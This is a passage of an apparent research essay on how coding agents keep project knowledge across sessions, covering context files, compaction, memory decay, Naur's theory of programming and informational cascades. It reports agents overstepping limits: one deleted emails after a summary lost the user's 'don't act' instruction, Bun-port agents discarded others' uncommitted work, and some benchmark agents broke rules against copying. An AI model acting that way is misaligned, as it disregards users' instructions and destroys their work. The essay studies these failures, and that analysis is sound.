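*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on success. It compared three conditions: no context file, the whole file in every session, and a set of topic pages that the agent could open as needed. Claude Code completed 53.3 percent of its runs without a context file and 55.6 percent in each of the other two conditions. OpenAI's Codex completed 58.8 percent without a context file, 56.9 percent with the whole file and 52.9 percent with topic pages. With only 17 tasks, however, the study would have missed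 even a true difference of 30 percentage points almost half the time.

Khatri also examined runs that had failed only a few tests and found that the agents had usually lacked skill rather than information. In one case, an agent built a complete optimisation but introduced a bug that no description of the project would have prevented.

One context file did change how Claude worked. It included a warning that the project's full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and its work took about a quarter less time. Khatri treats this as an exploratory result from a handful of tasks, but it suggests that saving time on the current task could harm the project, because full test runs are likely to reveal faults between modules.

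### Information that the code does not contain

Documentation can help a great deal when it contains information an agent could not learn from the code. Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, wrote three small programs to test this. One controlled access to a system by applying the first matching rule in a list. The intended behavior, described only in the documentation, was to apply rules in order of priority and let a refusal override a permission of equal priority. A weak model had to add a function that followed the intended behavior. It failed all three attempts without the documentation and succeeded in all three with it. The results were the same for the other two programs.

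Documentation that only repeated what the model could read in the code made no difference. Length also mattered little, since a 38-word description worked as well as a 664-word one if both contained the same facts.

The 1,000 ms limit is useful information because a worker could not learn it from the code of service three. The same is true of the original 800 ms and of the decision that only service five may open its own storage. A worker could learn more from a short context file containing these facts than from a long description of the project's folders.

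Arman and Molybog also tested descriptions on real problems from ten projects. When the agent did not have the relevant source file, giving it a description raised the average share of tests passed from 8 to 71 percent. When the agent had the file, descriptions brought no improvement. Workers on a large project are often in both situations at once, because they can see the code of their own module but may know the others only through descriptions.

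In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) found that a description can only partly replace code. They asked two models to rebuild five small libraries from context files alone. Only 13 percent of the versions by GPT-5.4 passed all of the original tests, and none of those by the smaller model, Gemma 4, did. Files that covered more kinds of information did not reliably lead to better code.

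### A compiler written in 2,000 sessions

Some developers have reported much larger projects. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the programming language C into instructions a processor can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how the agents worked in parallel on shared code over nearly 2,000 sessions. They produced 100,000 lines for $20,000, or about 50 lines and $10 per session.

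InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) reports that the compiler could compile Linux 6.9 for three types of processor. This is strong evidence that many short sessions can complete a large program, and nobody actively directed the agents while they worked. But Carlini had first designed the environment, tests and feedback that made this possible, according to a summary of his post. The approach worked only because the automatic checks were nearly perfect, according to another reader's notes.

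The agents also had a fixed target. People had defined the C language long before, and existing programs such as Linux and the database SQLite provided demanding tests. An agent that saw only a small part of the compiler could still test the whole by trying to build one of these programs. This makes up for a limited view much as timing a complete request does, but it would not reveal a slow decline in speed or clarity, because the program would still compile.

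Carlini could not fix all of the compiler's limitations. For example, it lacked a component for producing 16-bit code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison summarised a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who was generally impressed but argued that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates the writing of code. Willison has also called the compiler Anthropic's version of FastRender, a project by the coding-tool company Cursor.

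### Translating Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in more detail what people, tests and records each contributed when agents rewrote Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version himself in the language Zig. He reports that agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, in 11 days. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which owns Bun and employs him.

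Before translation began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Claude wrote the results in a file called `PORTING.md`. Agents then traced how the program used its data and recorded in a second file, `LIFETIMES.tsv`, how long each piece had to remain in memory. Other agents reviewed both files, and Sumner read them too.

The second file is a good example of a record that lets workers who each see only part of a project take account of the rest. Whether the program can safely discard a piece of data may depend on code in several other files. An agent translating one of the 1,448 Zig files could look up the answer in this record without reading all the others.

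Sumner tried the process on three files first. When he extended it to the rest, the agents began to interfere with each other. One ran a command that set aside uncommitted work, and another discarded changes. Sumner had Claude add a rule against such commands to the instructions and resumed with 64 agents in four groups. When he found a fault, he preferred to change the process that had produced it rather than correct the code by hand.

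Two other agents reviewed each change without seeing the reasoning behind it, and Sumner instructed them to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer found code that compiled without errors and looked plausible but would have freed memory while an outside library was still using it.

The agents translated all the code in about two days, but none of it compiled at first. Fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 more hours, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Bun's existing tests then showed whether the new version behaved like the old one. The tests contain about a million checks and are written in TypeScript, so they did not depend on the language Bun was written in.

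The agents had an unusually complete specification, because the old program showed them what the new one should do. Sumner had also decided to keep the old program's architecture, so they had fewer design choices to make than the agents in *SlopCodeBench*, who had to extend their programs without knowing the next requirement or seeing the tests. The difference in results may therefore be due more to the task and the available checks than to the memory files.

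The port also had a persistent worker, Sumner, who had known Bun since its beginning. For most of the 11 days he read the agents' output, looked for problems and changed their instructions. The records let him direct far more work than he could have done alone, but the project does not show that they could have replaced him.

In July 2026, Willison found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the Claude Code program, which suggests that its users were already running the translated Bun. Sumner had postponed making the code more typical of Rust until after the release, so the long series of small changes that could produce cross-module drift was still to come.

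## What is lost when summaries are rewritten

An agent's summary of its own work changes with every compaction, while a context file can stay the same for months. Each new summary draws on the previous one, so a fact that one rewrite leaves out is lost unless it is also recorded elsewhere.

### Why a short note cannot answer every question

Suppose the five services have gone through 1,000 changes, and someone might later ask a yes-or-no question about any change, such as whether change 37 altered how a service treats a missing address. A worker who knows all 1,000 answers writes a note and leaves, without knowing which question will be asked. A successor then has to answer that question from the note alone.

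Computer scientists call this the INDEX problem. In the version in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), Alice holds a list of *n* bits, Bob holds a position in the list, and Bob must name the bit at that position after a single message from Alice. The message has to grow in proportion to *n*, even if they may make random choices and Bob may sometimes be wrong.

*Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) gives a short proof for answers that are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. Before the message arrives, Bob's uncertainty about each answer is one bit. If he is to be wrong with probability at most *e*, the message must reduce that uncertainty to at most

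H(e) = −e·log₂ e − (1 − e)·log₂(1 − e)

Because the answers are independent, these reductions sum. A message cannot carry more information than its length in bits, so it needs at least *n*·(1 − H(e)) bits. For 1,000 questions, this gives the following minimum lengths.

| Chance of a right answer | Shortest possible note |
|---|---|
| 67% | about 82 bits |
| 90% | about 531 bits |
| 99% | about 919 bits |

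Answering twice as many questions takes a note twice as long. A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, so the bound is not a problem for a small project, but it means that no summary of fixed length can stay reliable as the history grows.

Real projects are easier than this in one respect, because their facts are related and one sentence, such as "no service has changed how it handles addresses", can answer many questions. A note can also be short if its writer knows what the reader will ask. The running sum of milliseconds is a single number even after 1,000 changes because the only question, about time, was chosen in advance. With drift, often nobody has chosen the questions in advance. A worker who discovers at change 1,000 that two services define "customer" differently, and wants to know when the definitions diverged, needs details that looked irrelevant when earlier workers wrote their summaries.

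A persistent agent with limited memory faces the same bound. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) uses a standard argument in which Alice runs a program on the first part of some data and sends only its saved memory to Bob, who resumes the program from there. The argument holds whether Bob is a new worker or the same worker after a pause, so an agent that compacts its own history loses information in the same way as a series of workers who pass on notes.

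The problem becomes trivial if Bob can ask Alice for the bit he wants. Naming one position out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, and the reply takes one. A project can do the same with a short note and a complete archive that the successor can search. Someone still has to store the whole archive, and the successor has to know what to search for, but nobody has to read all of it.

### Summaries that hardly grow

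Language models write summaries close to the fixed length that the bound rules out. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, tested four open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. When the text to summarise grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew threefold, from 981 to 3,015 tokens. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a "concise" one made little difference.

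The models also wrote different summaries of the same text. The researchers had each model summarise a text ten times and measured how similar the summaries were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the largest model, average similarity fell from 0.83 for texts of 4,000 tokens to 0.62 for texts of 96,000. Chance therefore partly determines which facts from a long history are kept. Summarising the history in small blocks and joining the summaries lets their combined length grow with the input, but shortens the history less.

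*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction as a prediction about what the agent will need later, and found that about 90 percent of compaction failures came from omissions. In its method, the agent takes its next few steps with its full history while another model writes the summary. A third model then checks whether the summary contains what the agent used in those steps. In coding tasks, 88 percent of the observed errors had first appeared by the third step, and the method improved accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. But a worker might not need the original 800 ms until change 101, so a check against the next three or four steps would accept a summary that omits it.

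### Twenty rewrites

Even a careful summariser loses a lot over many rewrites. If each rewrite keeps an item with probability 0.95, independently of everything else, then after 20 rewrites the share that remains is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Half the items are gone after about 14 rewrites. A comparison that needs several items is lost sooner, because all of them must survive. If the summary lists the starting times of the five services as separate items, and each has a 0.36 chance of surviving, the chance that all five survive is 0.36⁵, or about 0.6 percent.

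Real losses are not independent, which can help or hurt. If the five times are on one line, a rewrite will probably keep or drop them together, so the chance that all five survive is closer to 36 percent. Some kinds of item are also more likely to survive than others. Suppose half the items always survive and the other half survive each rewrite with probability 0.90. The average survival rate for the first rewrite is again 0.95, and after 20 rewrites 56 percent of all items remain, but only 12 percent of the vulnerable half do. If that half contains the limits and baselines, most of them will probably be lost despite the better average.

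### Instructions lost in compaction

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied one kind of information that is easily lost, the user's standing instructions about how to do a task. In one test, an agent reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the user told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

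For the main experiment, the researchers built 50 histories of about 100,000 tokens from each of three sources: records of tool-using agents, records of research agents, and ordinary chats. They wrote 15 constraints, such as a rule to draft emails but never send them, and added each one separately to a user's message in each history. This gave 750 cases for each source and compaction method. By default, the constraint went into the first message and explicitly applied to the rest of the session. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the constraint was still in the summary.

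The table shows the percentage of constraints that survived one compaction. "Anthropic" and "Pi" are two summarization prompts, and only Pi has a section for constraints and preferences.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less important words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3, Anthropic prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
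| Gemma-4, Anthropic prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the average over the whole table, which is 17 percent, but the individual results vary very widely and two of the methods included don't write summaries. They also tested GPT-5.4-mini on fewer cases and on histories of 220,000 tokens, so its results are not strictly comparable with the rest. The chats are the least like a project, because each joins more than 100 separate conversations.

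Constraints were also more likely to be lost the earlier the user gave them. In the tool-using sessions, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36 percent of constraints from the first message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the last. This can make drift harder to detect, because a project normally sets its limits and baselines at the start.

Wang and colleagues then stored the constraints separately from the summary. A small model read each user message as it arrived and added any standing instruction to a list, which the software attached to the end of every summary. The list contained 90 to 95 percent of the constraints. Telling the summariser to preserve every constraint was much less effective, and raised the share that survived in the chats to 38 percent at best.

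The list also changed what the agent did. When the researchers offered gpt-oss-120b a choice between following a constraint and breaking it, the model followed the constraint 93 to 96 percent of the time with the list and about 54 percent without it. With the complete history and no compaction, it followed the constraint 59 to 71 percent of the time. The model was more likely to follow a rule in a short list at the end than the same rule somewhere in 100,000 tokens. A persistent agent that kept its full history might therefore still overlook an early constraint.

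### Good scores and missing rules

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested whether compaction harms the work itself. They ran commercial models in one coding harness, OpenCode, on three benchmarks that required agents to reproduce research papers (PaperBench), rebuild existing programs without their source code (ProgramBench), or train small language models (PostTrainBench). They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, while no model averaged more than about two at the highest.

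Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have context windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every setting on the first two benchmarks. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. Results on PostTrainBench varied too much to support a conclusion.

None of the four alternatives consistently did better than an ordinary summary. One saved the full history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. With this method, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on PaperBench as with a summary alone, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries made no clear difference to Opus 4.6's score but lowered GPT-5.4's from 0.59 to 0.43. With two runs per setting on only a few tasks, the study could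 easily have missed moderate effects.

Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the design of the benchmarks. The goal never changes, and the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can reread most of what a summary leaves out.

ProgramBench forbids copying the original program or using the internet, and requires an original implementation. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the models were instructed to include constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

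After ten rewrites, 1.07 of the three rules were left, far more than the simple compounding model predicts. If every rewrite had independently dropped 31 percent of the remaining rules, as the first one did, about 0.08 would have been left. A rule that survives once therefore seems much more likely to survive again. Loss within one run may be slower still, because Opus 4.6 compacted less often than the two GPT models, and the figures for later summaries come increasingly from the models that omitted more rules.

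Some agents broke the rules against copying, but they started before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules cannot explain why they began.

### Comparing 17 percent with 81 percent

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 coding sessions with real users. They found 269 constraints that applied when compaction occurred, and 81 percent survived in the next summary. This seems hard to reconcile with the 17 percent in the other study.

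Much of the difference comes from the kinds of constraints the two studies counted. Wang and colleagues inserted constraints unrelated to the surrounding work. The real users' constraints concerned the current task, and more than a third described features the agent was building. Summaries lost only 6 percent of these feature requirements, compared with 36 percent of instructions about how to work and 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone.

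About 64 percent of those last two kinds survived. In the closest test by Wang and colleagues, which used 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, no method kept more than 29 percent. Differences between models could explain most of the remaining gap. Wang and colleagues used open models for this test, and even within Salle and colleagues' experiment, the share of rules kept in a summary ranged from 9 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex to 83 percent for Opus 4.6.

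The findings on task performance and on constraints are compatible, because a rebuilt program can pass all its tests even after the summary has lost the rule against using the internet. Both studies indicate that compaction mostly preserves what an agent needs to continue but often loses rules that leave no trace in the files.

The 1,000 ms limit is such a rule if it appears only in a user's message. The original 800 ms figure is a little safer, because a worker could retrieve the code from before change 1 from the change history and time it again, provided that it still runs. The team's agreement on 1,000 ms would not be in any old version of the code, but it would be in a saved history. Benchmarks rarely reward an agent for looking up an old agreement, so the fact that saving the history did not raise benchmark scores is weak evidence about its value for drift.

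### Memory that is worse than none

A later worker may notice that a summary lacks something, but has no similar sign that an entry is wrong. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had agents turn their experience into written lessons and revise these lessons as they worked. GPT-5.4 first solved 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from examples. The researchers then gave it the correct solutions to these puzzles one at a time, and it updated its lessons after each. When it retried the puzzles with these lessons, its accuracy fell from 100 to about 54 percent. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Since the solutions were the same, updating the lessons after each one must have caused the drop.

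Testing a model on puzzles it has just solved exaggerates any later decline, because some of the first successes were lucky. A broader test with 33 puzzles and ten runs avoids much of this problem. In that test, average accuracy was 58.5 percent without memory and 38.5 percent after ten rounds of memory updates.

Newer models that managed their own memory improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, rose to 80 with it, and ended at 68. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40 percent without memory, rose to 58 with it, and ended at 48, still above its original score. These memories contained lessons about solving puzzles, and facts about a project may be easier to copy correctly.

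*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory but failed with it. A language model that compared the runs traced 52 percent of these failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20 percent of all the failures. In others, the agent applied a valid item where it did not belong.

A correct entry can also become outdated. *STALE* (2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later observation makes a stored fact invalid without directly contradicting it. In the five-service project, the note "200 ms per service keeps us within the limit" becomes false when someone adds a sixth service, even if the worker who adds it never mentions the note.

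*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested how two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, handle facts that go out of date. Both products extract facts from conversations and store them. In the test, a user named Alice was at first an administrator and later lost that role. When the same conversation mentioned the change, both products updated their entry, and an agent that relied on it wrongly granted none of her 16 requests. When the change happened outside the conversation, both products still listed her as an administrator, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of the 16 requests with mem0 and 12 with LangMem. Short-lived workers are usually in the second situation because they rarely see what happens in other sessions.

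Stale entries are not always so harmful. In a pilot study, *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found a statistically clear effect for only one of the memory systems it tested.

### Claims that lose their limits

A rewrite can keep a statement and drop the conditions under which it holds. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a coding agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. The summary told it to remove the function everywhere, and the code broke when it did. Zhang and colleagues identify the same fault in written lessons, where a rule that worked for one type of puzzle lost its conditions and then interfered with others.

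Rewriting also removes expressions of doubt. In Kwon's tests, both memory products always turned a tentative remark about Alice's promotion into a plain statement that she was an administrator. A system that stored the original wording did not. When given the plain statement, all five models wrongly granted 81 percent of requests. When the entry said that Alice was "probably" an administrator, two models granted none and the other three granted 24 to 40 percent. Attributing the plain statement to a user lowered the rate to 47 percent for one model, but the other four still granted 79 to 81 percent.

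Kwon built these cases by hand to make the effect visible, and some of the models are old, so the percentages would not carry over to a real project. Rewriting could still distort a baseline. A worker might write that service four takes about 160 ms on an idle machine. If a rewrite shortens this to "service four takes 160 ms", a successor who measures 190 ms on a busy machine will infer 30 ms of drift that may not exist.

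### What the remedies cost

Pinning a constraint means attaching it unchanged to every new context, as Wang and colleagues did with their list. This works well for rules that someone has stated, though each one takes a little space. But their extractor uses only what users write, so a worker's own measurement of 800 ms would never be added to the list. It also adds entries without removing any, so if the team lowered the limit from 1,000 to 900 ms, the list could contain both limits.

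In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) go further with a method that never deletes anything the user wrote. When space runs short, a fixed procedure removes parts of the agent's own work, starting with completed actions, because their effects remain in the files. The paper reports that one session completed 89 tasks in a row with no measurable loss of accuracy. The agent has to label each stretch of work and name the earlier findings it relied on, and a wrong label can cause the procedure to delete something the agent still needs. To track drift, the agent would also have to save its timings separately, because a timing taken before an edit does not remain in the files as the edit does.

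Append-only logs stop losses from compounding, since every reader can go back to the original entry. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose between keeping raw records and condensing them into lessons, the agents mostly kept the records and were twice as accurate as agents that had to condense everything. But a log grows without limit and takes time to search, and the researchers doubt that raw records can be the long-term solution.

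*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* proposes a compromise in which each summary entry links to the evidence behind it, so that an agent can check whether the evidence supports the entry and whether the entry fits the current task. This helps with wrong and over-general claims if the project keeps the evidence and the agent reads it. It doesn't help with a fact that the summary has dropped entirely, because no entry remains to link to the evidence.

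Preserving expressions of doubt takes only a few words, but they have to be part of the statement. When Kwon attached a separate "unverified" label to a false entry from mem0, the models still wrongly granted 28 to 52 percent of requests. When told outright to distrust the entry, they refused to decide even when it was correct. The three models tested made no mistakes when they could consult a reliable second source, a staff directory. The five-service project has a second source for the current total, because anyone can time a request again.

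All these remedies depend on the agent using what it finds. In the harder tasks of *When Does Memory Help?*, the retrieved entries included the correct value in 55 cases, but the agent failed to act on it in 25 of them.

When workers already know they must track a quantity, they can apply the remedies in one short entry: "Complete request 800 ms before change 1, five services, idle test machine; see timing log, entry 1. Limit 1,000 ms; see design document, version 3." Software can copy this entry into every new context without a model rephrasing it, though someone has to decide that it deserves the space. Nobody thought to track the meaning of "customer", so workers can recover it only from the archive, which they will search only after something has seemed wrong.

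## Anomalies that nobody notices or writes down

People working on a project can keep every entry in its record and still miss a drift. The evidence may never have been written down, or it may be scattered across entries that nobody has connected.

### One field with two meanings

Suppose service two handles orders, service five stores accounts, and both use a field called `customer`. At first the field means a person with an account, and each service counts 40,000 of them. One worker changes service two so that people can buy without registering, and gives each guest a customer record. Another worker changes service five to stop counting people who have closed their accounts. Later workers build features on each meaning. All the changes are reasonable and pass their tests, but anything that uses both services, such as a refund or a monthly report, slowly becomes less reliable.

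Workers can miss this drift in three ways:

- They may not perceive it. The worker who adds guest orders sees only service two, where the new records look like the old ones.
- They may perceive it but think it too small to record. A worker who compares the monthly totals finds 12 more customers in service two than in service five. This is 0.03 percent of 40,000, so the worker blames a delay between the services and finishes the ticket.
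- They may record it where nobody connects it with other entries. The note on change 140 mentions a refund with no account to pay it into. The note on change 390 says that service five sometimes finds no customer, so the worker added a default value. The note on change 700 gives a difference of 60 between the totals. All three notes are accurate, but none mentions the meaning of `customer`.

Current memory software does little to connect such notes. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) reports that long-term memory systems often give limited support for tracing where an entry came from or checking whether it conflicts with newer evidence. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists "contradiction persistence" as one of four ways memory shared by many agents can fail, and proposes tracking which version of a fact is current. But the three notes don't contradict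 each other, and only a reader who knows what a customer was meant to be would see them as symptoms of one problem.

### A theory that documents cannot carry

The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that no document could pass on this kind of understanding. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' "theory" of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text is secondary. He took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory in this sense can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

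Naur named three things such programmers know that documents can't fully contain. They know how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, and what in the world the program can ignore. They know why each part is the way it is. When asked for a change, they can see how it resembles what the program already does. Naur held that nobody can reduce this sense of similarity to rules, just as people can't state the criteria they use to recognise faces and tunes.

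Naur's argument also explains how drift gets past tests. Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all produce the right behaviour. Some of these fit the theory of the program and others are patches that don't, and according to Naur only someone who has the theory can tell the difference. The guest records in service two might fit the theory or be a patch, depending on what the field was for.

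Naur's main example was a compiler that group A had written for one programming language and group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B had the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. When group B submitted its plans, group A found several major cases where group B had ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and had instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and could propose simple solutions within the existing structure.

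Other programmers took over group B's compiler and worked on it without group A's guidance. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that many kinds of additions had made it entirely ineffective.

Naur concluded that a program lives as long as a team that has its theory controls changes to it, and dies when that team dissolves, even if people still use it. New programmers can acquire the theory by working closely with those who have it. He called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", and thought a new team without such contact would usually do better to discard the program text and solve the problem afresh. By this standard, AI sessions that never overlap are working on a dead program from the second session onwards, unless a person who has the theory directs them.

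### Which part of Naur's claim evidence can test

Monperrus (2026) quotes Naur's conclusion about the compiler in *Knowledge as Code* and replies, "We claim the opposite." Coding agents remember nothing between sessions, so the theory of their programs must be recorded outside them, and code is the main place for it. Later workers can inspect and run whatever part of the theory is in the code, which they can't do with one in a programmer's head.

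This reasoning shows where the agents' theory would have to be, but not that a theory can exist there. Naur could answer that the theory is gone and the agents are patching a dead program. Monperrus also concedes that nobody can execute goals, values or the reasons behind a choice. Those have to go into comments, which no test checks. Whether a guest should count as a customer is a question of this kind.

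Some of Naur's claim is true by definition. He defines a program's death as the end of its team, so no observation could show a program outliving its team. His argument about similarity is philosophical, and if a new team succeeded with documents alone, one could always say that it had built a different theory. The empirical part is his prediction that changes made by people who have only the code and its documents will fit the design less well than changes made by people who have worked with the original team, and that the design will decay as the first group modifies the program.

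The compiler case agrees with this prediction, but it had no comparison group, and the decay could have had other causes, such as haste. The case also doesn't show that documents can't convey the necessary ideas, because the documents described the facilities that group B overlooked, and its members failed to see that those pages applied. Researchers could test the prediction by giving two groups the same program and documents, letting only one group consult the original team, and having judges assess the changes without knowing which group made them.

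No such test exists for coding agents, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Arman and Molybog's tests of documentation suggest that a few sentences can convey at least some of a designer's intentions. In *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, Burke (2026) contrasts Naur with Donald Knuth, who believed that well-written prose combined with code could convey a program's theory. Burke also describes a programming environment built on Knuth's idea.

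Burke used it for a project to date an ancient Greek poem by astronomical calculation. The coding agent almost immediately noticed an inconsistency in the example code, but it adopted doubtful assumptions from the written specification without flagging them, such as the direction of a mountain from the town of Mytilene. The inconsistency was visible in the text itself, whereas checking the direction meant comparing the text with the actual geography. The drift of `customer` is more like the second case, because each service is consistent with itself.

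### When a log shows only verdicts

Even when a worker does notice that the totals differ, a log can mislead later workers. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes informational cascades, situations in which it is rational for people to follow those before them, whatever their own information suggests.

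Suppose workers decide one after another whether the difference between the totals is a fault or a harmless delay. Both are equally likely before anyone checks, but the difference is in fact a fault. Each worker runs a private check that is right 70 percent of the time, but logs only "fault" or "harmless".

1. Worker 1 writes down whatever the check indicates.
2. Worker 2 can infer the result of the first check from the log. If the second check agrees, worker 2 writes the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two results cancel out and worker 2 tosses a coin.
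3. If the log now says "harmless" twice, worker 3 should write "harmless" too, even after a check that indicates a fault. The first verdict certainly reflects a "harmless" result and the second probably does, so together they outweigh one check.
4. Worker 3's verdict therefore reveals nothing about worker 3's check. Worker 4 is in the same position as worker 3, and so is everyone afterwards.

The first two checks are both wrong with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. But a wrong cascade can also start when the first check is wrong, the second is right and the coin toss goes the wrong way. The total probability after two workers is

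0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195

With a probability of 21 percent the first two verdicts differ, and worker 3 starts again from the beginning. If *p* is the accuracy of a single check, the probability that the workers eventually settle on the right answer is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

For *p* = 0.7 this is about 75 percent, so they settle on the wrong answer about 25 percent of the time. A thousand workers who read each other's verdicts are only slightly more accurate than one worker judging alone.

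The result is very different if workers also log what their checks showed, because later workers can then count all the results, including those that went against the verdict at the time. If the checks are independent, the majority is right with the following probability.

| Checks in the log | Majority of logged results is right | Long-run accuracy if the log has only verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 75% |
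| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| 21 | 97% | 75% |

With enough logged results, accuracy approaches 100 percent. Reading only the verdicts raises it from 70 to 75 percent, less than a fifth of the possible gain. According to a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, the share of the possible gain achieved this way stays below half in this model, however accurate the individual checks are.

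Workers should therefore log their observations as well as their decisions. Instead of writing only "harmless", a worker would write "Service two counts 40,012 customers and service five counts 40,000, both at 09:00. Judged harmless." A tally such as "eight workers found this harmless" would not be enough, because in the model a later worker learns no more from it than from the list of verdicts.

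The order of reading matters too. If the first person is known to be even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone follows that person and the group uses only one piece of evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from least to most senior, which reduced the influence of the most senior judges. A project could get a similar effect by having workers run and record their own check before reading earlier verdicts.

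Recorded observations also help when a verdict was right at first but later became wrong. "Harmless" may have been correct while only registered people could buy, and wrong from the day service two admitted guests. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) studied tool-using agents whose stored verdicts depended on conditions that later changed elsewhere. Recording what each verdict rested on, and consulting that record later, was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37 percent fewer verification calls in the main experiment. The method worked only to the extent that the writer had recorded the reasons.

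### Herding among language models

The theory assumes workers who reason perfectly and make independent errors. Several sessions of the same language model may well miss the same things, in which case 21 logged checks provide less evidence than 21 independent ones. Models may also follow each other without good reason.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues tested this with 13 models and 48 newly generated songs in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). Each agent saw the titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and recommended as many of the four as it liked. Some agents chose independently. Others saw how many recommendations each song already had, and a third group also saw the songs sorted by popularity. For every model, the researchers ran one population of 1,440 agents choosing independently and eight separate populations of 720 agents in each of the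 other two conditions.

The counts resemble a log that records verdicts without reasons, since no agent learned why earlier ones had recommended a song. All 13 models moved away from their independent choices. On average, they moved about nine times as far as people in an earlier music experiment when the songs were in random order, and about four times as far when the list was sorted. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did for 12 of the 13 models with lists in random order, and for all 13 with sorted lists. The models were also less able than people to recover from a bad start.

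The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and downloaded them. A song also has no correct rating, whereas a mismatch between totals has a cause that a worker can look for. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when lists were sorted. The strongest models of late 2026 were not among the 13 tested, and they might do better still.

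*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) gives another reason for caution. It criticises an earlier herding experiment for telling agents how many others had chosen each answer, because models can recognise the classic psychology experiment behind such a set-up. When agents had to infer others' opinions from a discussion, herding shrank considerably and in some versions disappeared. The song counts were just as explicit as those in the earlier experiment, though they came from real choices. Verdicts in a project log are also explicit, so the song experiment is more relevant here than the one based on discussion.

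### Long experience and the Challenger O-rings

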